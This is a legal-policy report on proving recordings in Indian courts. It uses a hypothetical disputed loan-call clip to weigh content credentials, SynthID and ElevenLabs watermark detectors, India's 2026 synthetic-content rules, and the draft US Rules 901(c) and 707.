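Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more users from installing certificates on their cameras but left existing certificates in place. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The revocation may still not take effect for everyone who checks a picture. heise's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images, and compares the difficulty to recalling the certificates that secure websites.

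Revocation also hurts honest users. Suppose an Indian photographer had taken a genuine picture of a road accident with a Z6III that September, and a court examined it two years later. After Nikon's revocation, the credentials on her picture would no longer be trusted, and neither would those on the pug picture. The court could instead accept any picture timestamped before the revocation, but then it would have to accept the pug picture too. Her section 63 certificate would be unaffected, because she could still truthfully state which camera she used and that it was working. She could also testify that she was at the roadside, and that testimony would now be her best evidence.

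The flaw became known quickly because Horshack published it, but a court has no way of knowing about a flaw that its finder kept secret.

### India's recording app for police

India already has a capture-time system, but only for the police. Section 105 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita 2023 (BNSS), the code of criminal procedure that took effect with the BSA, requires officers to make an audio-video recording of searches and seizures, preferably on a mobile phone, and forward it to a magistrate without delay. The National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's technology agency, built the e-Sakshya app for these recordings.

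Supreme Court Online's *Suri's Digital evidence updates* describes officers using the eSakshya app to record crime scenes, searches and seizures and upload the files to a cloud platform. Sharma's NIC page *eSakshya* adds that the app captures witness statements and that the system verifies and timestamps what it receives. The public cannot use the app. According to J&K Police's *eSakshya Onboarding*, a district officer creates authorised users for each police station, and these users install the app on their phones. The force also registers for storage called the Sakshya Locker.

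It is unclear whether the app hashes a recording on the officer's phone or the server does so when the file arrives. The difference could matter in court. Informatics, NIC's magazine, lists internet connectivity among the challenges. If an officer films a seizure in a village without coverage and uploads the recording that night, only a hash made on the phone would protect it during the hours in between.

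It is also unclear whether the system produces a section 63 certificate. Software could fill in the phone's details and the hash value, but not the two signatures. The officer could sign Part A as the person in charge of the phone. Part B needs an expert's signature, and on the Madras High Court's narrow reading, one of 26 notified laboratories would have to sign for every search video a prosecutor wanted to use. That is hardly workable, which is another argument for the wider reading that the Supreme Court thought possible in May 2026.

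If the app uploads while it records, the prosecution could argue that the file in the Sakshya Locker is primary evidence under Explanation 6 to section 57 of the BSA and needs no certificate. The argument is much weaker if the upload waits for a signal. In either case, a disc that an officer makes from the locker for the judge looks like an ordinary copy.

Section 81, in the text on India Code, might also help. It requires a court to presume that an electronic record is genuine if a law directs somebody to keep it, and if the record is substantially in the required form and comes from proper custody. A prosecutor could argue that the BNSS directs the police to keep search recordings. The defence could answer that the code tells officers to make a recording and send it to a magistrate, not to keep a record in a set form. No court seems to have decided the point. Even if the presumption applied,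 it would be rebuttable and would not show what happened before the officer started filming.

Police officers can have a stake in what their recordings show, so the defence needs a way to check them. Anyone can check a C2PA credential without asking the camera's maker, while a defence lawyer would presumably need the government's own records to test an e-Sakshya timestamp. If the app added a signature that anyone could check to each file as the officer filmed, the lawyer could test the file herself.

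### Whether a credential can satisfy section 63(4)

A credential cannot replace the certificate under present law. The person in charge of the device must sign Part A, and that person is the lender, not the company that made her phone. A credential also lacks an expert's signature and is not in the statutory form. *Arjun Panditrao* rejected substitutes for the certificate, so a signed file is not enough.

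The credential sits inside the file, so if the lender submits a copy on a pen drive, the judge cannot consider the credential until a certificate has made the copy admissible. If the lender brings the phone itself to court, the credential comes in with the original file.

A credential can still make the certificate more informative. The expert could run the checking software, write the result under "other relevant information" and enclose the report. She should also explain why the hash on the Indian form will not match the hash in the credential, since a lawyer who compared them might allege tampering. The form's hash covers the whole file, while the credential's hash leaves out the space that the credential itself occupies, so the two differ even when nobody has altered the file.

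Once the recording is in evidence, a trusted credential is directly relevant to the tests in *Ram Singh*. It is better evidence that nobody has tampered with the file than the lender's word, and a judge could reasonably give it considerable weight.

### Whether the statutory presumptions apply

Section 86 of the BSA requires a court to presume that a "secure electronic record" has not changed since it became secure, and that the holder of a "secure electronic signature" meant to sign or approve the record. The opponent can rebut both presumptions. Section 87 adds a presumption that most of the information in an Electronic Signature Certificate is correct. Under section 66, someone who relies on a signature that is not secure has to prove whose it is.

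These presumptions almost certainly do not cover content credentials. If they did, the lender would need no expert to establish that her file was unchanged. Section 2(2) of the BSA takes the meaning of undefined terms from the Information Technology Act 2000. Under that Act, Electronic Signature Certificates come from certifying authorities that hold an Indian licence. The government's 2004 rules treat a record as secure only if someone has authenticated it with a secure digital signature. Companies that sign photographs use certificates from authorities on C2PA's list, a private list with no status in Indian law.

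Section 19 of the 2000 Act lets the government's Controller of Certifying Authorities recognise a foreign authority, and an authority on C2PA's list could also apply for an Indian licence. Until either happens, a court cannot extend the presumptions by analogy, because section 86 expressly creates no presumption for ordinary electronic records and signatures. The lender would have to prove the credential by calling someone with the skill to check it and explain the result.

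Recognition would change less than it seems to. A court would presume that the file had not changed since the phone signed it, which software can verify in seconds. It would also presume that the phone maker meant to sign. Neither presumption is about the borrower. Similarly, under section 90 of the BSA, a court may presume that an email matches what the sender's computer transmitted, but must not presume who sent it.

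### The loan recording with a credential

The clip in the lender's case has no credential because her phone did not sign it. Running it through a signing program in August 2025 would not fix this, because the new credential would protect the file only from then on, and the hash on her certificate already does that.

If her phone's recorder had instead signed every call automatically, the versions of the clip would look quite different to a judge.

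| What happened | What the file would carry |
|---|---|
| The recording is genuine and complete | A trusted credential with a timestamp from 3 March |
| She cut it in an editor that supports credentials | A new credential listing the cut and the earlier recording |
| She cut it in an ordinary editor | No credential, or one that no longer matches |
| She stopped recording before he mentioned the three lakh he had repaid | A trusted credential |
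| She copied a cloned clip onto the phone | No credential from the recorder |
| Someone played the clone to her during a real call | A trusted credential |

The missing credentials are informative here only because the recorder signs everything. If 95 per cent of genuine recordings from such phones reached court with their credentials intact, and fakes never had one, a missing credential would multiply the odds of a fake by 20. Today the share of genuine clips with a credential might be only 2 per cent (both figures are invented), so a missing one would multiply the odds by only about 1.02. The borrower's lawyer therefore gains almost nothing by pointing out that the lender's clip is unsigned, unless he can show that her phone normally signs.

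Default settings therefore matter more than the cryptography. If signing were an optional mode, as on the new iPhones, the lender could say she had not switched it on, and for most people that would be true.

Credentials would not detect the recording she stopped early or the clone played during a real call, because in both cases the phone did record the sound that reached it. The judge would still need the phone company's records for those two.

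## What watermarks and compulsory labels can tell a court

A content credential helps an honest party who recorded something real. The borrower in the loan case instead needs evidence that the lender's clip came from a voice-cloning program. The company behind the program may have left that evidence in the clip, since many AI companies hide a watermark in their output, a signal that people can't see or hear but a detector can recognise. Since February 2026, Indian rules have also required online services that offer AI generation tools to label what their users make.

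### How SynthID hides and finds a mark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of Google's SynthID watermark used for pictures. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels of a finished picture very slightly. A second, the decoder, takes any picture and returns a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked it. Google trains the two together so that the decoder can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, while limiting how different the marked copy may look. It also alters the pictures during training so that the encoder learns to make marks that survive everyday changes. A mark can also carry a short hidden message, for example to tell one company's pictures from another's.

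The decoder's score means little without a threshold. To set one, Google's engineers run the decoder on a large set of files that they know to be unmarked. For a disputed file, they count how many of the unmarked files scored at least as high, add one, and divide by the number of unmarked files plus one. The result is called a p-value. If 4 of 9,999 unmarked files scored at least as high, the p-value is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. A detector that reports a mark only when the p-value is 0.1% or less should raise a false alarm on at most about one unmarked file in a thousand, provided the disputed file resembles the files in the set. With 9,999 files, the p-value can't fall below 1 in 10,000, so a company that promises one false alarm in a million needs about a million unmarked files.

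The engineers can run the same test on files they know are marked. If the score fits both groups, or neither, the detector can return an inconclusive result.

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID that Google supplies to partners on 10,000 photographs, with 30 kinds of everyday alteration. With the threshold set for 0.1% false alarms, it detected 99.98% of the marks when the alterations varied in strength and 99.72% when they were as strong as the test allowed. These figures come from Google itself, which doesn't seem to have published equivalent rates for speech. An expert who quotes 99.72% for an audio clip is therefore using a figure measured on photographs.

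Independent tests have been small so far. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker, which looks for SynthID marks in OpenAI's own output, flagged none of 200 real images. This is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of real images would still flag none of 200 about one time in twenty.

### Why a missing mark says so little

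Suppose 1,000 disputed clips reach the courts and 50 of them are forged. Only 10 of the forgeries come from generators whose marks the detector can read, and it finds 9 of those. It also wrongly flags about one of the 950 genuine clips. A clip with a detected mark then has about a 90 per cent chance of being forged, up from 5 per cent before the test. Among the 990 clips without a detected mark, 41 are forged, or 4.1 per cent, so a negative result barely changes the probability of forgery.

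The gap comes mostly from the 40 forgeries made with tools that leave no readable mark. If 45 of the 50 forgeries came from generators whose marks the detector can read, and it still found nine in ten of those, a clip with no detected mark would have about a 1 per cent chance of being forged. Every figure here is invented except the false-alarm rate, which is the rate Google aimed for with pictures.

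*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) warns that people are likely to misread watermark statistics without help interpreting them. In court, for example, a lawyer who hears that only one in a thousand unmarked files scores as high as a clip did may tell the judge that the clip is 99.9 per cent certain to be fake, when the chance in the example above is about 90 per cent.

A positive result also doesn't prove that a recording is fake. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID mark means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the content. If the lender had used an AI tool that marks its output to remove background noise from a genuine recording, the detector could report a mark on words the borrower really spoke. An expert should therefore say that the content was "made or edited by" the AI tool, and the judge should ask the lender what she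 did to the file.

### Whose marks a detector can read

Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026, after more than a year of limited access. The detector accepts pictures, video and audio. EBU Spotlight compares the other public detectors that appeared by the summer.

| Detector | Whose marks it reads | Takes audio |
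|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Yes |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI | Yes |
| Meta's checker | Meta, which uses its own watermark | Yes |
| TikTok's checker | TikTok and its sister apps | No |
| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | ElevenLabs | Yes |

The last row matters most for the loan clip, because ElevenLabs sells voice cloning. The company adopted SynthID in June 2026, but Google's portal does not list it, and ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* states that no other platform can currently read its marks. ElevenLabs also generally does not mark speech that customers make on its site with other firms' models. According to its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, marking began with free users' speech and some paid features, and nothing ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 carries a mark.

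The lender signed her certificate in August 2025. If she cloned the borrower's voice with ElevenLabs, there was never a mark to find.

| What the lender did | What the detectors would report |
|---|---|
| Recorded a genuine call | No mark |
| Cloned his voice with ElevenLabs in 2025 | No mark |
| Cloned it with a program on her own laptop that adds no mark | No mark |
| Cloned it with ElevenLabs in December 2026, for a later lawsuit | Probably a mark, in ElevenLabs' own detector only |
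| Cloned it with a tool that the SynthID Detector covers | A mark, if it survived |
| Cleaned up a genuine call with such a tool | Perhaps a mark |

If the lender's lawyer files five printouts showing that no detector found anything, the judge should give them almost no weight. Google's own help page encourages people to trust such results. It says that if Gemini, Google's AI assistant, finds no SynthID mark, the picture or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", and only later mentions that a mark may go undetected after many alterations.

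The ElevenLabs detector can report a positive without finding a watermark. If it finds none, it falls back on a classifier, a program that guesses from the sound of the clip. The company reports 99% precision for the classifier on unmodified files, meaning that 99 of every 100 clips it flagged came from ElevenLabs. That figure presumably applies only to the mix of clips the company tested. The classifier is a general detector and has the usual weaknesses of such programs on forwarded phone audio. Anyone who brings a positive result to court needs to find out which method produced it.

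### How well marks survive

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission, Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) find that leading audio watermarks work almost perfectly on clean files, but note that most audio reaches people in compressed form. In one test they cite, an older open-source method misread about 3% of the bits in its hidden message on untouched audio and roughly 14% after common alterations, while a neural-network method misread about 0.5% under similar conditions. In another test, re-recording sound in a room could weaken or destroy every watermark then available.

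Newer work is mostly about AI programs that rebuild a recording instead of merely compressing it. *CRAW* (2026) reports that these programs significantly degrade existing audio marks, and presents a design meant to withstand them. The first version of that design resisted well but sounded noticeably worse, and adding an error-correcting code restored the quality without weakening the mark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) notes that marks trained to survive one AI compression method can still fail against another, and reports promising results from training against two recent methods together. A company's claim that its mark is robust therefore covers only the treatments it tested, and a court would want to know whether those included the messaging app that the lender used.

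Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, writes that the watermarks in ElevenLabs audio survive trimming, changes of speed and conversion to another file type, but doesn't report how often. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also reports a Reuters finding that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

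Text watermarks are weaker still. In the 846 tests reported in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), rewording removed every detectable mark made by two of the methods. The paper's SynthID set-up also flagged 5.4% of reworded human texts as AI-generated. These failures hardly matter for the fake chat in which the lender's cousin promises repayment by Diwali, because the chat is too short to hold much of a mark and the cousin would probably type it rather than generate it with AI.

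Serra and colleagues point out that when a detector finds nothing, the result does not show whether somebody removed a mark or there never was one. A damaged content credential is more useful here, because checking software can at least report the damage.

### False marks on genuine recordings

A mark that appears on a genuine clip would harm the lender much more than a missing mark would harm the borrower, because the judge will have heard that a positive result is strong evidence, which is generally true.

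A detector could flag unmarked speech by statistical accident. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) measured how often this happens. Most audio methods had false alarm rates at or below 2.5% after every kind of compression tested, but AudioSeal, an open-source method, flagged between 46% and 75% of unmarked clips after eight rounds of one AI compression program. Eight rounds is far harsher than what an ordinary forwarded voice note goes through. Even so, the result shows that a threshold set on one kind of audio can be badly wrong on another. The lender's lawyer should therefore ask an expert what recordings the company used to set its threshold, and whether they included compressed phone calls in Hindi or Marathi.

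An attacker could also forge a mark. *Reject and Report* (2026) warns that putting a valid mark on an authentic photograph could make it look AI-generated. Existing checks for forgery are poor. In the paper's tests, one check caught only 20 to 24% of one kind of forgery, yet raised an alert on about 97% of genuine images that had only been blurred. Serra and colleagues add that research on audio marks typically considers only removal, not forgery.

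Google has some defences against copied marks. Gowal and colleagues tie each mark to the picture that carries it, which makes the mark hard to move to another picture. They also suggest requiring a match with Google's stored record of what it generated. Fletcher makes the stronger claim that nobody can copy a mark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate, but does not describe how the company tested this.

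If the borrower added a mark to a copy of the lender's genuine clip, the copy's hash value would not match the one on her section 63 certificate. A mark on the copy proves nothing about the original, so whoever runs the detector should first hash the file to confirm that it is the certified one. The hash would not reveal a mark added before she signed the certificate in August, but until then only she had the file, and she had no reason to add one.

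A second opinion from a general deepfake detector may not catch the error either. In *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), adding watermarks to genuine speech raised the share that a detector wrongly called fake from about 4% to 13%. The detector probably learned to treat watermarks as a sign of fakery because the fakes it was trained on often carried them. A false watermark on a genuine recording could therefore produce a positive result from both the watermark check and the detector.

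### India's rules on synthetic content

MeitY notified an amendment to its 2021 rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. Freshfields explains that an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records for other people, or provides a service connected with those records. This includes telecom networks, web hosts and social media platforms.

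The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information". Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) gives the core of the definition as audio, visual or audio-visual information that is "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified, or altered". It must also appear real and depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for reality. The definition excludes text alone. The rules exempt routine or good-faith editing, such as noise reduction or compression, that does not materially change the meaning. They also exempt ordinary document preparation and work that only improves accessibility or quality. Cleaning up the loan recording would therefore be exempt, but removing the borrower's remark about the three lakh he had repaid would not, because it changes what he admitted.

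An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain unlawful content, including false electronic records and deceptive imitations of a person's voice or statements. It must label other synthetic content prominently, which for audio means a spoken disclosure at the start, and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata. The October 2025 draft would have required an audio label to fill the first tenth of a clip, or four seconds of the loan recording, but the final version sets no fixed length.

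The labelling duty doesn't cover a cloned recording of someone admitting a debt, because that is unlawful content the tool should have refused to make. The rules therefore give a judge no reason to think that a clip without a label is genuine.

Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label those that are. The lender never posted her clip, so these duties did not apply to it. Platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to act on a court order or government notice to remove content, and SCC Online (2026) notes that intermediaries must remind users of their rules at least every three months. These duties may reduce the number of deepfakes in circulation, but few of them affect a file that is copied from a phone to a pen drive and given to a district judge.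 A clone made in 2025 predates all of them, and someone who runs a voice-cloning program on her own laptop uses no intermediary.

The European Union's duty is wider in one respect. Article 50(2) of its AI Act applies to providers of generative systems whether or not they host content, and it covers text as well as sound and pictures. Providers must mark output in machine-readable form, with exceptions for standard editing and insubstantial changes. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. According to Ropes & Gray, an amending law adopted in June gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, an extension that has just ended. COBALT adds that providers need not go back and mark content already in circulation before August. Companies that sell in both Europe and India will probably mark everything, so over the next few years unmarked clones should become slightly rarer,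 and the absence of a mark should become slightly stronger evidence that a recording is genuine.

### Getting the result before a judge

Anyone can upload a clip to the SynthID Detector, but a screenshot of the result is a copy of an electronic record. The Madras High Court held in *R. vs. B* that only Jio could certify Jio's call records. By that reasoning, the borrower could not certify a result that Google's computers had produced. It would be safer for an expert to run the detector herself on the certified file and testify to the result as one of the grounds of her opinion. The lender's lawyer could then question her about it.

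An expert who relies on a public detection portal would struggle to meet the *Jai Lal* requirement that she give the judge the criteria for testing her conclusions, because the portal reports an answer without the data behind its threshold. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* explains that in most current systems the detector contains the key that the generator uses, so anyone who holds the detector can forge marks. Uploading files to a portal avoids this risk, but the expert cannot examine the tool. Google can also update the decoder at any time, as Gowal and colleagues note, so a clip that tests negative before the trial might test positive during it. The expert should record the date of the test, and the court should keep the file so that somebody can repeat it.

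The company that made the clone could offer much better evidence than a portal. Fletcher writes that ElevenLabs can trace content back to the user who generated it. If its records showed that an account in the lender's name had produced a 40-second clip on 2 March 2025, the borrower would hardly need a watermark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* warns that marks that identify accounts can also be used for surveillance, which is a fair reason to require a court order for access.

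No Indian court seems to have decided whether an AI company must answer such a request. A civil judge can summon a company in India to produce its records, but probably cannot make it run a test and write an opinion. If the records are with a parent company in the United States, the Indian office may say that it doesn't have them. The judge could then send a letter of request under the Hague Evidence Convention, to which both countries belong, but this is slow, and few people would pay for it in a dispute over five lakh rupees. The police are better placed, because the 2021 rules require intermediaries to give authorised government agencies information within 72 hours of a written order. The borrower should hurry in either case, because the rules oblige an intermediary to keep a user's registration details for only 180 days after the account closes. If the lender closed hers in April 2025,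 the details could be gone by October.

Anything the company sent would itself have to be proved. An engineer's signed letter is an ordinary document, so she would normally have to testify to prove it. A printout of the account history is computer output and needs a section 63 certificate. The company could meet the four conditions more easily than the lender can, since its servers log what every user generates. Part B would be harder, because if only notified examiners may sign it, a laboratory in India would have to certify records on servers abroad that it has never seen. If the judge had ordered the certificate and the company sent the records without it, the borrower could rely on the impossibility exception in *Arjun Panditrao*, but if the company ignored the summons, he would have nothing to certify.

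## Proposals to change how recordings are proved

Laboratory reports, call logs and a cloning company's records can help a judge only if someone obtains them, and the section 63 certificate does not require anyone to do so. Reformers in the United States, Britain and India have proposed rules that might require it. The proposals differ mainly on whether the person offering a disputed recording or the person denying it must act, and on how much that person must show.

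### Certificates that nobody has to file

American federal courts require little proof that a recording is authentic. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims, even if the judge is not convinced. If the loan case were in a federal court, the lender could meet this standard by testifying that she was on the call and knows the borrower's voice.

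State courts have similar rules. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse that rested partly on a video someone had sent to the victim. The police never found the device that made it. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court thought this was enough to admit the video. The defence lawyer pointed to famous deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording. A rule requiring proof of how a recording was made would have excluded this video.

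Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let parties authenticate two kinds of electronic record by certificate instead of calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), which covers data copied from a device, a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, in practice a comparison of hash values, shows that the copy matches the original. The opponent must have notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

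Rule 902(14) resembles section 63, but nobody has to use it. Under a similar rule in India, the lender could testify that the clip on the pen drive is the one from her phone, without paying an expert. A tenant suing for a small deposit could do the same. The main objection is that the borrower would lose the written details of the device that the Indian form gives him. He could still request them, and the phone, through discovery before trial, which India's civil procedure code also provides for. The change would be worth that loss for small claims, though it would do nothing about clones.

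### The draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, has a working draft aimed at deepfakes. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, would have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and would normally have to give notice before trial. If the challenger met that burden, the item would be admissible only if the party offering it showed that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft also covers items certified under Rule 902, so a voice clone with a hash certificate could still be challenged.

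The committee's note adds that testimony from a witness who knows the voice will not ordinarily be enough once the challenger has made the required showing, because such a witness, like the lender who trusts her brother's voice note, may honestly mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

| Version of the clip | What the borrower can show | Effect of the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, and he only calls it a deepfake | Nothing | No inquiry, and the low bar applies |
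| A clone copied onto her phone | A call history with no call on 3 March | Inquiry, and she needs more than her own ear |
| A clone played during a real call | Very little | Probably no inquiry |
| A real call that she cut | His memory of the missing remark | None, because nobody used generative AI |

One objection is that the borrower must produce evidence first, although most of it is on the lender's phone. The committee answers that otherwise anyone offering a recording would have to prove, at some expense, that it was not fabricated whenever an opponent alleged a deepfake. The borrower's burden is also light, since he need only give a reasonable person grounds to find fabrication. An honest borrower whose phone company has already deleted its records could still fail to meet it.

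The limit to generative AI is harder to defend. The committee justifies the higher standard because anyone can now make a deepfake cheaply and jurors struggle to spot it. But cutting a sentence out of a recorded call is even cheaper, and listeners cannot hear what was removed. The committee has asked for advice on covering all AI, which would still leave out a call edited without AI. An Indian version should cover any alleged fabrication, whatever tool the forger used.

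Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) mentions a rival draft by Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman. Their draft would keep a similar first step, then admit the item only if its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger, according to the text quoted in NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). This test is circular in the loan case. The clip is highly probative if the borrower said the words and worthless if he did not, so the judge has to decide whether it is authentic before she can weigh anything. Under the committee's wording, she decides that question directly.

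Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wants judges rather than juries to decide authenticity. Her submission to the committee cites research arguing that eyewitness testimony and metadata checks cannot reliably catch sophisticated fakes (Delfino (2025)). According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she says the committee dismissed her idea "out of hand". Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier make a broader criticism. According to their paper's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the federal rules rest on an unstated premise that the people who decide authenticity can tell real media from synthetic. This criticism applies to judges too, so having them decide authenticity does not solve the problem.

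Indian judges already decide this. In the lender's civil suit, the judge must find the admission probable before relying on it, so requiring the same degree of proof before he admits the clip as evidence would change very little. The requirement would matter more in a criminal trial, where a doubtful recording might otherwise be admitted and influence how the judge sees the other evidence. Indian law lacks the draft's first half, a stated point at which a denial obliges the judge to investigate.

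The Delhi High Court's order in the BPTP case set a very low threshold for testing a disputed recording, since Naresh apparently got his laboratory examination just by denying the recording and asking for one. *Huang v. Tesla*, an American case over a fatal crash, suggests a middle course. Tesla's lawyers would not accept that a video of Elon Musk was genuine, because he is often the target of deepfakes, and the judge tentatively ordered him to answer questions about it under oath. Mitchell, who finds the few American rulings very inconsistent, cites this as an example of judges' impatience with baseless claims. A borrower who had to deny the clip under oath, and say where he was that evening, would at least risk something by lying.

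### Why the Americans are waiting

The committee considered Rule 901(c) in May 2025 and kept it in reserve, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes. A year later it again decided not to publish the rule, mainly because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of the 931 judges surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center, about 1.6 per cent, had faced a deepfake challenge. Most of the judges still favoured a rule, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most would give no weight to a bare claim of "deepfake", so the first half of the draft mostly matches what they already do.

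The survey can count only the fakes that somebody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication was revealed in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that he used AI. The rule-makers learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

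The committee hopes that a polished draft would be "ready to go without delay" if things got worse. That looks optimistic, because the draft still needs public comment and then several more approvals. Delfino had earlier estimated that judges would wait at least three to five years. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the AI drafts are necessary. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were by then "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Neither rule seems to have moved since.

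### Rule 707 and the detector printout

The committee's other draft, Rule 707, deals with output that a party openly presents as AI-generated. It would not apply to the loan clip, which the lender offers as a phone recording. It could apply to the borrower if he ran the clip through a free detector and filed a printout labeling it fake. An expert who relied on the same detector would have to show under Rule 702 that her method was reliable, but it is unclear whether Rule 702 covers a printout filed without an expert.

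The original text of proposed Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the Rule 702 tests to machine-generated evidence. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objected that this would encourage unreliable evidence. The fear is that litigants would read the rule as permission to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

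Roth is right about the present law, and the committee's 2026 redraft goes further to meet the objection. It would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. The borrower would therefore ordinarily need an expert to use a free detector's result in court, which is one more reason for him to pay for one. The requirement seems fair, given how often detectors wrongly flag genuine phone audio.

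Indian judges could use the committee's list of questions without any change in the law, because *Jai Lal* already requires experts to give the judge the means to test their conclusions. The questions include whether the system's training data represents the people in the case, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, whether someone independent of the developer has tested it, and whether the opposing party can examine it. The answers would count against a detector trained mostly on clean English speech if the recording were a forwarded call in Marathi.

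Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the original text, with the Department of Justice voting against. Comments closed in February 2026. Some people thought the problem did not exist yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought it was already serious in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee put off a new round of comment until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

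### Mendones, and a duty on lawyers

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California judge detected a fake witness without a deepfake rule. The claimants had filed three videos that were supposed to show the same woman, Geri Haas. According to the judge's order, as quoted by the legal technology organisation EDRM, one appeared to show a real interaction. In the other two, her face barely moved and the picture looped. The judge suspected that nine exhibits had been altered or made with generative AI.

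On 11 July 2025 the judge ordered the claimants to answer questions about the files in signed declarations (eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*, 2025). They also had to explain why she should not end the case or refer them to the district attorney. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus. The judge observed that this was a problem for Maridol Mendones, one of the claimants, because Apple's AI features need a much newer phone. On 9 September she dismissed the case with prejudice, so the claimants cannot sue again on the same claim (Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*). In November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

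An Indian judge could already do most of this, because the BSA allows judges to put any question to a party and order the production of documents or things. In the loan case, the judge could ask the lender which app recorded the call, whether the file ever left her phone and how long the call lasted. Her answers would be on record before she knew what the phone company's log contained. The method works only if somebody becomes suspicious first, which was easier in Kolakowski's case because the fakes were bad and there was a real video of the witness to compare them with.

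Since August 2025, Louisiana's Code of Civil Procedure has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer breaks the rule if he offers false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing the problem, when he knew of it or would have found it with reasonable diligence. Under this rule, the lender's lawyer would have to do more than accept a clip through a messaging app in June. He would presumably want to see the phone, the original file and the call log, and might notice that the call lasted six minutes but the clip only 40 seconds.

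Lawyers cannot detect clones any better than judges can, but diligence does not require them to, because asking for the log needs no technical skill. A more serious problem is that the duty covers only people with lawyers. The Mendones claimants had none, and NCSC knows of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly filed AI-generated evidence. Some lawyers might also turn away a poor client whose genuine recording has an untidy history, because they would be penalised for a wrong guess.

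### Britain after section 69

Until 2000, section 69 of Britain's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made prosecutors show that a computer was reliable. Since then, the courts have presumed that computers are reliable unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the sub-postmasters who ran the branches were blamed for theft and false accounting. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, traces them partly to the presumption that computers work correctly. Sub-postmasters could not rebut it because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

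It is tempting to conclude that Britain should have kept its certificate. Section 69 would probably not have saved many sub-postmasters.

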